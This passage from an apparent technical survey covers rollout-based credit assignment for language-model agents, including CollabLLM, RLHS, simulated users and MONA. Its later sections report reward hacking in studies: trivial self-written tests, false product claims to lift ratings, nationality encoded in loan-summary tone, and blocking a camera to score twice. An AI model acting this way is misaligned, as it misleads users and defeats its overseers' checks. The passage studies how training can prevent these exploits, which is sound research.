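The step scores that Fan and colleagues added to GRPO come from a commercial decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. It reads the task, the log and the final outcome, and for each step estimates the probability that the step made progress. The credit added to GRPO's is:

$$c_k = w\,\frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability for step $k$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities over all attempts at the task, and $w$ is a weight. The credit still differs between steps when every attempt fails.

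On household tasks in rooms the agent had not seen in training, the success rate rose from 63.7% with GRPO to 92.9%. On WebShop, it rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Scoring a full training run on the household tasks took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20. The runs still finished sooner than GRPO's because the agents needed fewer steps.

With the formula above, an agent trained on WebShop learned to browse more and buy less. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored below average and its searches above average. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with other purchases.

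Judged progress differs from an action's value. The coding agent's immediate deployment might well count as progress towards a working service, especially if the decision model is given the successful outcome, but rollouts would show the 70% chance of failure. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their credit is an extra objective and can change which policy training produces. Their main comparison includes PPO and methods that pool matching states, but no method that runs fresh rollouts from each step.

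### How far the comparisons match compute

Each experiment held something equal between the methods, but none held total compute equal.

| Comparison | Held equal | Different |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO and GRPO | Solutions used for training | Rollouts from every step |
| SRPO and GRPO | Eight rollouts per problem | About 1.5 times the training hours for SRPO |
| C3 and MAGRPO | Eight scored answers per problem | Ten messages for C3, 16 for MAGRPO |
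| In-context critic and GRPO | 1,024 attempts used for training | Training the critic, and the extra attempts it reads |
| Decision model and GRPO | Attempts per task and rounds of training | The decision model's knowledge and computation |

C3 has the strongest claim to efficiency because it generated fewer messages than the methods it was compared with, but its large gain came from one model on one benchmark. The timing comparison between VinePPO and PPO comes closest to comparing total compute, and it shows that rollouts can be worth the compute they use when they replace a critic. It is still unclear whether rollouts are a better use of compute than more GRPO training, although the double-rollout experiments of Qian and colleagues suggest that extra attempts can bring rapidly diminishing returns.

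The rollout experiments in this section used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and fairly short solutions. VinePPO's solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, a small fraction of what reasoning models can write on a hard problem. Longer solutions have more steps to evaluate and more opportunities for the model to correct itself, so both the compute needed for rollouts and their benefit could be very different.

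The tasks were also unusually easy to score. A program could check each answer, so rewarding a rollout took little computation and was mostly reliable. Returning to an earlier point only required feeding the text up to that point back in. None of these methods had to restore a running service or predict how a person would reply.

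## Rollouts with simulated users and simulated consequences

Rollouts of a conversation need a model that plays the user, because a person who has read one reply can't respond to a different one as if they hadn't seen the first. If the value of a reply depends on what the user does afterwards, such as buying a product, the rollouts also need a model that predicts the consequences.

The user's goals, knowledge and patience are part of the state, but most of them never appear in the transcript, so the experimenter has to supply them. The rollouts then estimate a reply's value with the simulated user, which may differ from its value with a real one.

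### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Training from human feedback usually scores each reply on its own. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, argue that this encourages a model to answer a vague request at once, even when a question would have served the user better. Their method scores a reply by the conversations it leads to:

1. Start from the conversation so far, up to the user's latest message, and a goal such as a target document. The simulated user knows the goal, but the assistant doesn't.
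2. Have the assistant write a candidate reply.
3. Let a language model play the user while the assistant keeps answering, for a window of at most $w$ further turns.
4. Score the whole conversation.
5. Sample three continuations in this way and average their scores.
6. Train the assistant to favor replies with higher averages.

If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $f$ a continuation and $g$ the goal, these averages estimate what Wu and colleagues call the multiturn-aware reward:

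$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

This is the action value $Q$ of the reply, with the assistant and the simulated user as the continuation policy. The score has three parts:

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J$$

$S$ measures success at the task, $N$ counts the tokens the user has to read and write, and $J$ is a language-model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ was 0.0005. If a clarifying question leads to working code after 800 tokens and the judge's rating is 0.7, the conversation scores 1 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.3. If the model instead answers immediately, guesses wrong, and the code still fails after 1,000 tokens, a conversation rated 0.5 scores 0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. If the clarifying question were scored alone, it would get no credit for the task, because it contains no code.

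OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was the assistant. The simulated user was instructed to make vague, low-effort requests and occasional mistakes, and it could end the conversation once its goal was met. One training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same message and makes the higher-scoring reply more likely.

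To test whether looking ahead matters, Wu and colleagues trained versions with windows of one, two and three turns and compared them with versions trained on immediate rewards. One of these immediate rewards was the same three-part score with a window of zero. On document editing, the versions that looked ahead produced better documents, used fewer tokens and engaged the user more. Longer windows generally helped, but Wu and colleagues chose two turns to limit computation.

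The next table gives the main results with simulated users. BLEU measures how much of the target document's wording the final text shares.

| Task | Untrained | Prompted to ask questions | Trained with PPO | Trained with online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Code (pass rate) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |

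Wu and colleagues summarize the gains in task performance as 18.5% relative to the prompted model. In absolute terms, online DPO gained two to four points. Ratings of interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on documents, which is less surprising because the training score directly rewarded engagement.

The trained model also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

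In a study with real users, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the prompted model or the trained one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

These results show that the whole training procedure helped people write, but not how much the rollouts contributed, because no participant used an assistant trained on immediate rewards. The small model may have improved partly by imitating the larger GPT-4o, which wrote the replies in the initial training conversations.

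### Rating a reply after its simulated consequences

Some of the harm from a bad reply appears only after the conversation ends. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a shopping chatbot that can see product features hidden from the customer. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the customer rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, when they can only guess whether the purchase will turn out well, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic.

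Their alternative adds a simulated outcome before the rating:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, consults the chatbots of two stores and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
3. The customer says which store gave the better service.
4. The chatbot trains on these preferences.

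RLHS stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". The rater looks back on an outcome that a model sampled as one possible future of the reply, so the outcome is a rollout and the credit is forward-looking. Hindsight credit assignment, by contrast, starts from outcomes that occurred.

#### Keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulation

The chatbot's words should influence the simulated customer's decision, as they would a real customer's, but they must not influence the simulated facts. Suppose a store's listing doesn't give a television's resolution, and the model that simulates the outcome gives it a 20% chance of being 8K. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0.

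If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it claims that the television has 8K resolution, the customer is 90% sure, buys it and expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so immediate feedback favors the false claim. A simulation that ignores the claim and gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K returns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the honest reply scores higher. But if the simulating model uses the conversation and also assigns the claim a 90% probability, it returns 0.8, and the rollout favors the false claim too.

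Liang and colleagues therefore propose keeping the conversation out of the prompt of the world model, which simulates outcomes. They argue that the world model's errors then don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the predictions. But the errors can still do harm. If the world model wrongly predicts that most cheap televisions have 8K resolution, a chatbot can earn high scores by steering customers towards them.

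#### Satisfaction and true utility

Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and, if the product was suitable, the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The table shows the final results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

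| Feedback in PPO training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. The last row shows that even a small, less accurate world model removed most of the harm.

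Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both based on a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they did not reveal the difference in outcomes. However, the shopping was artificial. Participants received their requirements from the experimenters, chose from a few set questions and read replies the chatbots had written in advance.

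In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the true rate of agreement were 80%, ten matches out of ten would still happen about 11% of the time.

The simulation also left out part of the harm. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on simulated consequences said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which met the requirement. The true utility was 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1, but the simulation included no information about products the customer hadn't bought, so the rating couldn't reflect the loss.

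### What simulated users get wrong

Researchers compared simulated users with real ones much more closely in 2026. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service-style tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and rarely showed realistic frustration. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

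Simulated users can also know too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared real and simulated user replies in conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's position. The main simulator, a GPT model, adjusted its pushback to the assistant's stance far less than real users did. Its objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was wrong, and it even corrected the position it was supposed to hold. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users, and a prompt that limited the main simulator's knowledge also helped.

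If the simulated user spots every error, rollouts underestimate the harm a false reply would do to someone who believed it, as they do when the continuation policy is too strong.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter for training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator. Some simulators were models prompted to play a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Training used GRPO with one score per conversation, so it didn't estimate the value of each reply, but it relied on simulated users in the same way.

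The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, and in a study in which 283 people compared replies side by side.

| Simulator used in training | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-playing model with varied personas | 61.3% | Not tested |
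| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People had no detectable preference for the assistant trained with the basic role-playing model (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). Using a larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters did, raising the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 67.9% to 75.0%.

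Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators not used in its training. When both assistants talked to the basic role-play simulator, the one trained on it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When both talked to the fine-tuned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. The first assistant had adapted to patterns in the role-play simulator's behavior that the fine-tuned simulator didn't share.

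That can't be the whole explanation, because 72.9 is still 12 points above the untrained assistant's score with the same simulator, yet people saw no improvement. Some of the gain may have come from learning what the language-model judges rated highly.

CollabLLM did find that real users benefited from an assistant trained with a role-playing model. The two experiments used different assistants, scores and training methods, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

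A policy can learn to exploit any consistent difference between simulated and real users. Suppose an assistant can answer at once, which succeeds 55% of the time, or ask a question first, which leads to success 80% of the time if the user replies. Simulated users reply 95% of the time, but real users reply only 60% of the time and otherwise leave. Asking therefore has a value of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 in rollouts but 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 with real users. Training would teach the assistant to ask, although answering at once is better for real users. Similarly, an assistant could learn to leave errors for the user to catch if simulated users catch them more reliably than real users do.

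### Credit for futures that exploit the score

Rollouts with a perfect simulator would still depend on the score. They credit an action for every future that scores well, including futures with reward hacking, in which the agent gets the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

Suppose the coding agent writes its own tests before it writes the code, and the reward is 1 if the code passes them. The agent writes thorough tests half the time and trivial ones the other half.

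| Tests | Code passes the tests | Code works |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 60% | 60% |
| Trivial | 95% | 30% |

The rollouts give a state value of 0.775 and an advantage for trivial tests of 0.95 − 0.775 = +0.175. If the reward measured whether the code works, the state value would be 0.45 and the advantage −0.15. The estimator is working correctly, so more rollouts would only make the wrong sign more certain. Single-episode returns contain the same incentive but with more noise, so more precise credit could teach the agent to exploit the score sooner.

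Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking because it takes at least two steps. For example, an agent that writes trivial tests earns no reward until it also writes code that passes them. These strategies can be harder to detect than a single bad action, since each step may look harmless.

### Replacing later outcomes with an overseer's judgment

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It keeps the immediate reward in the action value $Q$ but replaces the expected later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how promising the action looks:

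$$\text{credit} = r(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

The approval $r^A$ looks ahead, but it must not use what happened after the action. The overseer can be a person or another model.

In the coding example, suppose the overseer checks whether each test is correct but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The trivial and thorough sets then get the same approval, say 0.9, and both have zero advantage. The agent still earns a reward for code that passes, but that reward credits only the coding step, so training doesn't favor trivial tests even if the overseer fails to recognize the exploit. To teach the agent to write thorough tests, however, the overseer would have to prefer them.

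#### Experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods:

- **Writing tests and code.** The reward for the tests covered correctness but not coverage. Ordinary training led a Gemini model to write simple tests and code that passed them but often failed better, held-out tests. MONA earned less of the measured reward but produced code that did better on the held-out tests.
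- **Reviewing loan applications.** The model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, with harsher wording for English applicants than for otherwise identical Welsh ones. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made no difference.
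- **Pushing a box into a hole.** In this small grid game, a camera ends the episode when one box goes in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the figures from the released data: ordinary PPO exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes, whereas MONA never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried using rollouts to produce the approval. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the resulting reward became the summary's approval. The model again learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy responded to it. Freezing the continuation policy therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking if the action can steer that policy towards a high-scoring exploit.

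They see the same danger in RLHS, because its raters respond to simulated outcomes. But MONA can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step, such as a false claim about a television. If the overseer believed the claim and approved it, the chatbot would learn to lie, just as it did under immediate feedback. Simulated consequences can expose that lie, but they also restore the incentive to exploit flaws in how the simulation scores outcomes.

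#### The cost in performance

If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, MONA's ideal policy does at least as well as the expert from every state. The reasoning is the same as for Bertsekas's rollout algorithm. An agent trained with MONA can therefore outperform the overseer, but it won't learn a plan whose merit the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players at the time but later proved brilliant.

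Because of this drawback, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead. They intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

Good approval may also be hard to produce. Heath replaced the exact approval in the box game with the predictions of simple trained classifiers. The best agent never exploited the camera but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have been too incompetent to find the exploit.
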